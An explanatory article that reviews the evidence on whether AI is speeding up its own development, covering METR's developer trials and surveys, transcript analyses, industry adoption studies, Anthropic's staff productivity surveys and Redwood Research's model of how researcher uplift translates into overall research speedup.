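# Has AI begun to speed up its own development? The evidence for and against

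## What would count as AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies build their most capable systems, called frontier models, through software engineering and scientific research. Since 2025 they have given a growing share of that work to the models themselves. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI agents do most of this work. These are language models that run code and use other software over many steps to finish an assigned task.

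The statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines. The full form of this process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better able to do so than the last. Anthropic writes that the field has not reached that point. The open question is whether the help AI already gives is speeding up AI progress.

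### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. This produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent, partly by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed.

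These stages are a poor guide to who does what, because the same job, such as writing code for an experiment, is part of all of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore sorted the work by activity. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of occupations and their tasks, groups more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

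Suppose a team suspects that filtering the training text more strictly would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth the time and computing power. The team then designs a test, perhaps comparing two small models that differ only in their training text, and builds it by writing the filter and preparing the datasets. To run the test, the team trains both models on a cluster of chips and steps in when machines fail. It then analyzes the scores to judge whether the difference is real or noise. Finally, it reports the finding to colleagues, who decide whether to try the filter at a larger scale, and the cycle starts again.

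Epoch AI's researchers also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings subjective, but a scale like this lets us ask which parts of the job AI has taken over. OpenAI later sorted its own agents' work by the same six phases.

AI development uses people's time, computing power ("compute") and data. Most of the compute goes into exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that models generate) and models that the companies never released. An AI agent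 that helps a company choose and run better experiments therefore affects the larger part of its compute budget.

### The chain of claims

The argument that AI speeds up its own development usually consists of five claims: AI writes code, tasks take less time, researchers produce more of value, the company's AI progress speeds up, and that faster progress leads to further speedups. People often offer evidence for one claim as if it proved the next. Each claim needs its own measure, and the claim about value needs two.

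| Claim | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code | Share of code | The fraction of new code that AI produces |
| Tasks take less time | Time speedup | How many times longer a task would have taken without AI |
| Researchers produce more of value | Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it |
| Researchers produce more of value | Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, at a fixed amount of computing power |
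| The company's AI progress quickens | Overall research speedup | The factor by which AI help raises the pace of a company's AI progress, after all bottlenecks |
| The gain feeds on itself | Recursive self-improvement, in the full form | AI systems design and build their own successors, each better able to do so than the last |

AI can write a lot of code without saving any time, because instructing an agent, waiting for it and correcting its work can take longer than the typing they replace. In an experiment with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that tasks took about 20% longer when the developers used AI tools. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the figure doesn't show how they affect developers' speed in 2026. But it does show that the amount of AI-written code is not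 enough to establish that AI saved time.

Time saved is also different from value added, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request but not for a document, and the engineer still divides the day evenly between the two, the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

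There are at least three defensible answers to how much AI has helped. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. The third answer compares the value of the two days' work, which requires a formula for value. METR uses the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

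Under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift always lies between the speedup on the tasks people used to do and the speedup on the tasks they do now. This order holds if people divide their time to produce the most value and correctly judge where AI helps. People may do neither, and METR accepts that the order could then reverse. The gap between these measures also widens as AI improves. When a pull request that used to take five hours takes one, the speedup is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, while value uplift is 2.24. An engineer could then truthfully say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, even though the value they produce has only slightly more than doubled.

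METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but the project hardly needed it, so the time saved overstates the gain. The same problem affects a METR (2026) analysis of transcripts, which estimated that seven of METR's own technical staff saved time by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with a coding agent in January 2026. The analysis treats those factors as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Measures of speed can also understate the gain, since they miss cases in which AI makes a more valuable task possible for the first time.

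An engineer who builds twice as many features that customers want has a value uplift of two, but may add nothing to the development of the next model. Researcher uplift therefore needs its own measure.

### Amdahl's law

Even within research, AI speeds up some activities far more than others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole. If a fraction p of the original time goes to a part that becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

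1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a researcher spends half of a forty-hour week coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, the twenty hours of coding shrink to two and the other twenty hours stay the same, so the same work takes twenty-two hours. The formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding became instantaneous, the speedup would be only 2. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even an infinitely fast version of that function would make the program only four times faster.

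The computer architect Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the original argument, without equations, against computers that relied on many processors working in parallel. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on managing data, which seemed impossible to divide among processors. Even if engineers cut that overhead to half or, at best, a third of its size, it would limit the speedup to five to seven times.

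The law also implies that the next large gain has to come from work other than coding. Once coding takes two hours of a twenty-two-hour load, making it another ten times faster raises the total speedup only from 1.8 times to just under 2. Doubling the speed of everything else would raise it to 3.3. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

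Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, so it is a cautious estimate for people who can rearrange their week. For METR's engineer it gives 1.33, the same as the speedup on the old tasks, while the value uplift was 1.41. How much rearranging helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Kwa (2026), in an analysis of researcher uplift at Anthropic, uses a standard economic formula in which this elasticity can vary. For the tenfold gain on half the work, that formula gives Amdahl's 1.8 with an elasticity of zero and about 3.2 with an elasticity of one. Kwa does not claim to know which elasticity fits AI research, so two people can agree on every measured time saving and still differ widely on how much value it adds.

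### From the researcher to the company

A researcher uplift of two, as Kwa uses the term, means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. It does not mean that the company's models improve twice as fast. A team whose share of the cluster can run twenty experiments a week might use AI to prepare forty, but the cluster would still run only twenty. The team would gain something by running the best twenty, and how much would depend on how well it picked them. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that researcher uplift would have to reach about 3.5 before the overall pace of progress doubled.

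Human attention can also be the scarce resource. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. The company also finds that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals. Choosing goals is part of research judgement, the skill of telling which problems, experiments and results deserve attention. This skill matters most when a team decides what to do and when it analyzes the results. If agents run experiments quickly but people choose among them no faster than before, the time people take to choose limits how fast the research can go.

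Suppose AI speeds up a company's progress, so that a new model arrives every eight months instead of every twelve. This speed-up leads to further speed-ups only if each new model helps with research more than the last one did, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If each model helps only as much as the last, the company is still faster than it would be without AI, but new models keep arriving every eight months and there is no feedback loop.

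In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger loop in which AI systems could find software improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements, with many copies working in parallel around the clock. They think at least some speed-up is plausible, but that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it. Sceptics in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stress how far agents that carry out engineers' requests are from agents that run the whole development process.

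### Faster than without AI

Measuring an overall research speedup means comparing a company's actual progress with the progress it would have made with the same people and computing power but without AI help, which nobody can observe. Comparing this year with an earlier year is a poor substitute because other things changed too, including spending on compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

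If a company's models improve twice as fast as they did two years earlier, and extra computing power alone would have made them improve 1.6 times as fast, then AI help accounts for a factor of 1.25. The pace of progress can also understate AI's contribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to maintain the current pace. If progress would have slowed by a third without AI, and AI help exactly made up the loss, the overall research speedup would be 1.5 even though the pace had not changed.

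Changes in method complicate the comparison further. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Within the same few months, companies also began to use more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts. A trend break, meaning a date after which a quantity changes at a clearly different rate, is not enough to identify the cause.

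Researchers look for such breaks in three measures of the models themselves. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person twelve hours, though the model itself may need far less time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Equal steps on that scale may not be equal steps in ability, because their size depends on the statistical model used to build the index. Pretraining loss, which some sources call log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

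## Do experiments show that AI makes programmers faster?

The most direct way to measure a speedup is to randomly assign which tasks a programmer does with AI and compare how long the tasks take. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that early experiments of this kind mostly used artificial tasks. In one that found a 56% speedup, developers built a very basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in models' training data. Other studies followed people at their real work but counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without any gain in productivity when people write longer code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

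### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects contained about 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers described each task before the flip, they could not make themselves look faster by splitting work into smaller pieces. They could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks, and on those they were free to pick any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's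 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a time speedup of about 0.84 in the terms of the previous section. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, and the estimate corrects for this. Without the correction, the difference would have been 34%.

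The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers judged their work reasonably well in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. Their mistake was specific to AI, which is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them.

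Developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it slowing them down, so the slowdown is surprising. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. First, developers kept using AI because they wrongly believed it was helping. Second, the slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew how to do, where they had less to gain from help. Third, the projects were large and old. Fourth, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line of code must stay so that old data still works. Fifth, the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and on tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

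The evidence went against six other explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the slowdown. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 screen recordings. The evidence was mixed or missing for the remaining ten explanations, including lack of practice. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but the trial could not show what much longer experience would do. Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions about any single factor.

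The 19% figure applies to experts working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might already give substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown was plausible in early 2025 but much harder to believe with the models released a few months later. They had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial, for fear of having to do them without AI. Withholding tasks in this way became a serious problem when METR tried to repeat the experiment.

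### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across more varied projects, some smaller and newer. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Those central estimates correspond to time speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04.

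METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because some developers kept themselves or their tasks out of the trial. More developers than before stayed out because they refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

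A small example shows how this biases the result. Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten tasks, and every task takes two hours without AI. AI cuts two of Ana's tasks to half an hour each and doesn't change the other eight. It halves the time for each of Ben's tasks. Without AI, they would need 40 hours in total. With AI, Ana needs 17 hours and Ben needs 10, so the true time speedup is 40/27, or about 1.5. But suppose Ben declines to join the trial, and Ana withholds the two tasks on which AI helps. The trial then covers only Ana's other eight tasks and finds no effect. The coin flip doesn't fix this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks that people submit.

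The bias depends on developers being right about where AI helps, and the 2025 trial gave reason to doubt that they are. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this using METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The developers' expectations therefore seem to contain some information, and withholding the tasks they expected AI to shorten would lower the average speedup. But these estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they can't be used to determine how much time AI would have saved on the 20-hour tasks that never entered the trial.

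METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, working without AI would look faster than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how much time the original task had taken.

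METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described the acceleration as material. This is a reasonable reading, but it relies on the likely direction of the bias and on conversations with participants. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, so the measurements alone do not establish a speedup.

No redesign removes the difficulty completely. METR could decide who gets AI by person instead of by task, so that nobody could withhold the tasks they most want to do with AI. But then even more enthusiasts would probably refuse to take part, since they would risk losing AI for all of their work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent withholding, but those tasks would be less like people's real work.

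### Estimates from transcripts

Amy Deng's transcript analysis for METR, described in the previous section, used a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of the seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. Deng estimated the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time spent gave each person a time-savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

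Deng treats these numbers as a soft upper bound, partly because they include "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, about three and a half would not have existed without AI, and they made up roughly 47% of the time that the work would have taken by hand. Transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings does twenty hours of work in eight, a total speedup of 2.5.

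The model's estimates also seem too high. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by staff. The two usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, but the model's was higher in most cases. When several staff members estimated their own daily savings, each gave a lower figure than Deng's method did for them.

The person with the largest saving also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR's trials timed one task after another, so they may miss gains from running several agents at once. The transcripts probably overstate the effect of AI, and the late-2025 trial probably understates it. But the true effect for programmers in general might not fall between the two sets of figures, because they come from different people doing different work.

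### Code that passes tests but fails review

An agent can finish a task quickly and still leave a person with a lot to do. AI companies often report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of these problems. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

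Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a full score, meaning a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

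Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions broke something else or failed to fix the original problem. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact share is out of date. The study still helps explain the earlier slowdown, because a solution that passes its tests can take a long time to repair. Models could already solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own in early 2025, when the developers in METR's experiment were losing time with them.

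### More code, but how much more software?

The largest studies of 2026 observed people who chose to use AI and estimated what they would have done without it. Researchers therefore didn't have to persuade anyone to work without AI, but people who take up a new tool may differ from those who don't, which could bias the estimates.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers at Microsoft who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. The researchers used the records of engineers who never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected. The gain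 lasted for the four months of the study, whereas the gain in an earlier study of Cursor had vanished by the third month.

These engineers already had AI autocomplete and chat, so the 24% is what the new agents added to those tools. The gain is in merged pull requests, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge is different from a gain in value. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

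Two other studies tracked work from code through to finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) analyzed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used the internal records of 718 companies to compare those that adopted agents early with those that adopted them late or not at all. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what the researchers would have expected without adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes to code.

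| Output | Demirer and colleagues: autocomplete and agents combined | Chen and Stratton: agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 1.30 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Finished work | 1.3 (software releases) | No significant change; more than 1.12 ruled out (completed tasks) |

The two columns differ so much partly because Chen and Stratton measured the effect on whole companies, including engineers who rarely used the agents. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but they also took longer to finish.

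In both studies, the gain is much smaller by the time software is complete. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review, which took longer after companies adopted agents and more often ended in a request for changes. Demirer and colleagues also attribute it to the stages that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In the previous section's example of a tenfold gain on half the work, that value would give an uplift of about 2.0, slightly above the 1.8 from Amdahl's law. However, the estimate comes from software projects, and AI research may differ.

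Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that the coding effort of 669 open-source developers stayed about the same after they started working with agents. They tested somewhat more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer. Their reviews became quicker and less thorough, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the agents' effect on reviews.

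Programmers who finish a task faster with AI can also end up understanding their code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built a small web game faster and more accurately, but they understood their own code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend it without the agent. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares two kinds of AI help. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, also found that AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among people who used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work.

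Study results disagree, which is not surprising given how many ways there are to measure productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that AI coding assistants can improve productivity, but that the evidence does not support one simple answer for every setting.

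### Researchers at AI companies

These numbers are hard to apply to the people who build frontier models. The developers in METR's 2025 trial used models that are now far out of date, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, staff have had much more practice with much better agents, so we should expect them to gain more than the people in the trials did.

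Their skill could have the opposite effect. Experts in the 2025 trial gained least from AI on the code they knew best, and one remarked that an agent could not beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of a project. An engineer who has maintained a company's training software for years is in a similar position, unlike a researcher who writes a short script to test an idea, because the script is new, has no conventions to follow and may only need to run once. Untidy code also matters less in such a script, although a hidden bug could make a bad idea look good. The effect of AI may therefore differ greatly between two people on the same team.

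The tasks differ even more. METR asked its developers for tasks of two hours or less, and timing began after they had decided what to do. Epoch AI divides a researcher's work into six phases, and these tasks fall mostly in the building phase. A researcher also has to choose an experiment, wait for computing power and work out what the result means, and none of these trials measured whether AI makes those steps faster or better. A large time speedup in such a trial would be evidence that one part of AI research had become quicker, but it would not establish the researcher uplift, let alone the company's overall research speedup.

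A randomized trial inside an AI company would come closer, but it would probably have a severe version of METR's selection problem, because some of the heaviest users of AI would be asked to work without it. Deng suggests that the companies analyze their own staff's transcripts and publish the results. Those analyses would cover the right people and tools, but they would still tend to overstate the gain.

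## How much faster do AI researchers say they work?

Without a randomized trial inside an AI company, the most direct evidence about its researchers' productivity comes from asking them. Their answers can cover a whole job, including the decisions and analysis that the trials left out. But people have to imagine doing their work without AI, and they can get this wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Published estimates for 2026 range from about 1.15x to 4x, partly because they measure different things.

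### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR wanted to measure value uplift separately from speed, and defined value as whatever respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

METR asked respondents about the value of their work in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to match last month's value, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value they would have produced without AI. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median was 3 times.

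METR expected the speed figures to be higher than the value figures, because people take on less important work when AI makes it quick. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, a time speedup of 3.9, yet the website may add almost nothing to the academic's research. METR was surprised that the gap between the two measures was not larger. One possible reason is that people often think about speed even when asked about value, which would make the value figures too high as well.

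Answers also differed noticeably between the value questions. METR designed the months question and the fraction question to match, so someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say they would have produced about half as much value without it. Some of the range from 1.4 to 2 therefore comes from the wording of the questions.

METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial wrongly believed they were getting at about that time. The survey's respondents were different people and may not have made the same mistake, but the similarity between the two figures is not evidence that their estimate was right.

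METR's own staff reported less value uplift than any other group. They may have known about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, which is the explanation METR weakly favours. Alternatively, they may have corrected too far, or their work may be of a kind that AI helps with less.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 times or more to at least two value questions. For two of them, it could see public results of the work and was confident that they had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of AI agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

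The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which would make sense if the tools greatly increased the value of their work. METR considers this weak evidence because it had an AI model estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, the answers varied enormously, and most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

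These respondents do not represent technical workers in general, let alone the staff of frontier AI companies. METR found them mostly through its employees' contacts, GitHub, academic directories and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions, mostly for its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, 16 employees estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2 times as productive) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5 times). With only 16 answers, a single answer of 700% accounts for 44 percentage points of the mean.

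A survey of fewer than twenty people for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, also gave a median of 2 times, with a mean above 3. If these answers closely tracked the models' usefulness, a better model should have produced a higher median, but the groups were too small and too different to reveal a trend. METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic nevertheless relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

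The next survey was larger and gave a much higher figure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later released only to selected partners, compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The comparison covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

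The wording matters because METR had guessed that people answering Anthropic's surveys were thinking about their current tasks, which include work they took on only because AI made it quick. The March question excludes whole projects of that kind. It does not exclude extra work within a project, such as more charts or a tool that nobody needed, and output is still different from value. But if the answers are accurate, the gain in people's core work is very large.

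Anthropic expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower" but doesn't say by how much. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and it cites METR's research on developers who overestimate AI's effect. METR describes the survey as a poll on Slack, which suggests that people answered quickly.

Another result in the Mythos Preview system card gives more reason for caution. Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time. Answers about a fourfold gain in output could also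 change after such a discussion.

Anthropic has since disclosed less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, refers to internal productivity estimates but gives no new survey figure, citing competitive reasons. It describes the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also gives no survey figure and describes the effect as "short of" a doubling. The omission of "well" is too little to show that the estimate rose. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative.

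### Dario Amodei's estimate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much smaller number on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026. He thought coding models were giving "maybe" a 15% to 20% "total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. He did not define the phrase, but it resembles "total factor productivity", economists' term for the productivity of all inputs together, so it seems closest to an overall research speedup of 1.15 to 1.2 times.

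Amodei spoke before the Mythos Preview poll, so his figure is best compared with the median of 2 for Opus 4.6. Both could be right, because people can produce twice as much while the company speeds up by only a fifth if chips and other limits hold back the rest of its work.

| Who gave the estimate | Date (2026) | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 349 respondents (medians) | February–April | Value uplift | 1.4 to 2 |
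| METR's 349 respondents (median) | February–April | Time speedup | 3 |
| 16 Anthropic staff (median) | February | Self-reported productivity | 2 |
| 130 Anthropic research staff (median) | March | Output on projects they would have had anyway | About 4 |
| Anthropic | April | Overall research speedup | Below 2 |
| Amodei | February | Probably overall research speedup | 1.15 to 1.2 |

The April estimate comes from the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic started from the fourfold survey result and allowed for the computing power needed to test promising ideas at scale.

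### What a true fourfold gain would imply

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, set out to test the survey result. It first interprets the figure as a "serial labor acceleration" of four, its term for a researcher uplift of four across everything technical employees do, including meetings and thinking.

Redwood then estimates what such an uplift would do to AI progress. It assumes that progress in algorithms, the methods used to build and train models, depends on labour and on computing power for experiments:

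rate of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With four times the effective labour and the same compute, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. The overall research speedup is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

An increase of that size is close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as dramatic acceleration. If Redwood believed the fourfold figure, its median forecast for AI that matches people at AI research would fall from five years to about two and a half. Most of that change would come from concluding that today's models are further along than it had thought, and less would come from the faster pace itself.

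Redwood does not believe the figure. It guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift is about 1.55 across all technical work and 1.75 for research engineering. It thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Amodei's estimate of a 15% to 20% overall speedup fits this view fairly well, since it corresponds to a researcher uplift of roughly 1.45 to 1.6 under Redwood's formula. The median of 2 from the Opus 4.6 survey would imply an overall speedup of about 30%.

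Anthropic responds in the system card that individual productivity does not carry over one-for-one to research progress. That alone does not conflict with Redwood's argument, because 1.75 is below 2. Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much uplift it would take to double research progress. Anthropic estimates that it would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40. Redwood's formula gives about 5.3, and the rule of thumb Kwa cites gives 3.5.

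The exponent on labour explains much of this difference. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speedup from a fourfold uplift between about 1.3 and 2.1. For a doubling to require an uplift of 40, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below that range. Either Anthropic thinks extra labour is worth very little without extra compute, or it does not regard its survey as a measure of researcher uplift. Redwood raises the second possibility and asks Anthropic to say so if it is true.

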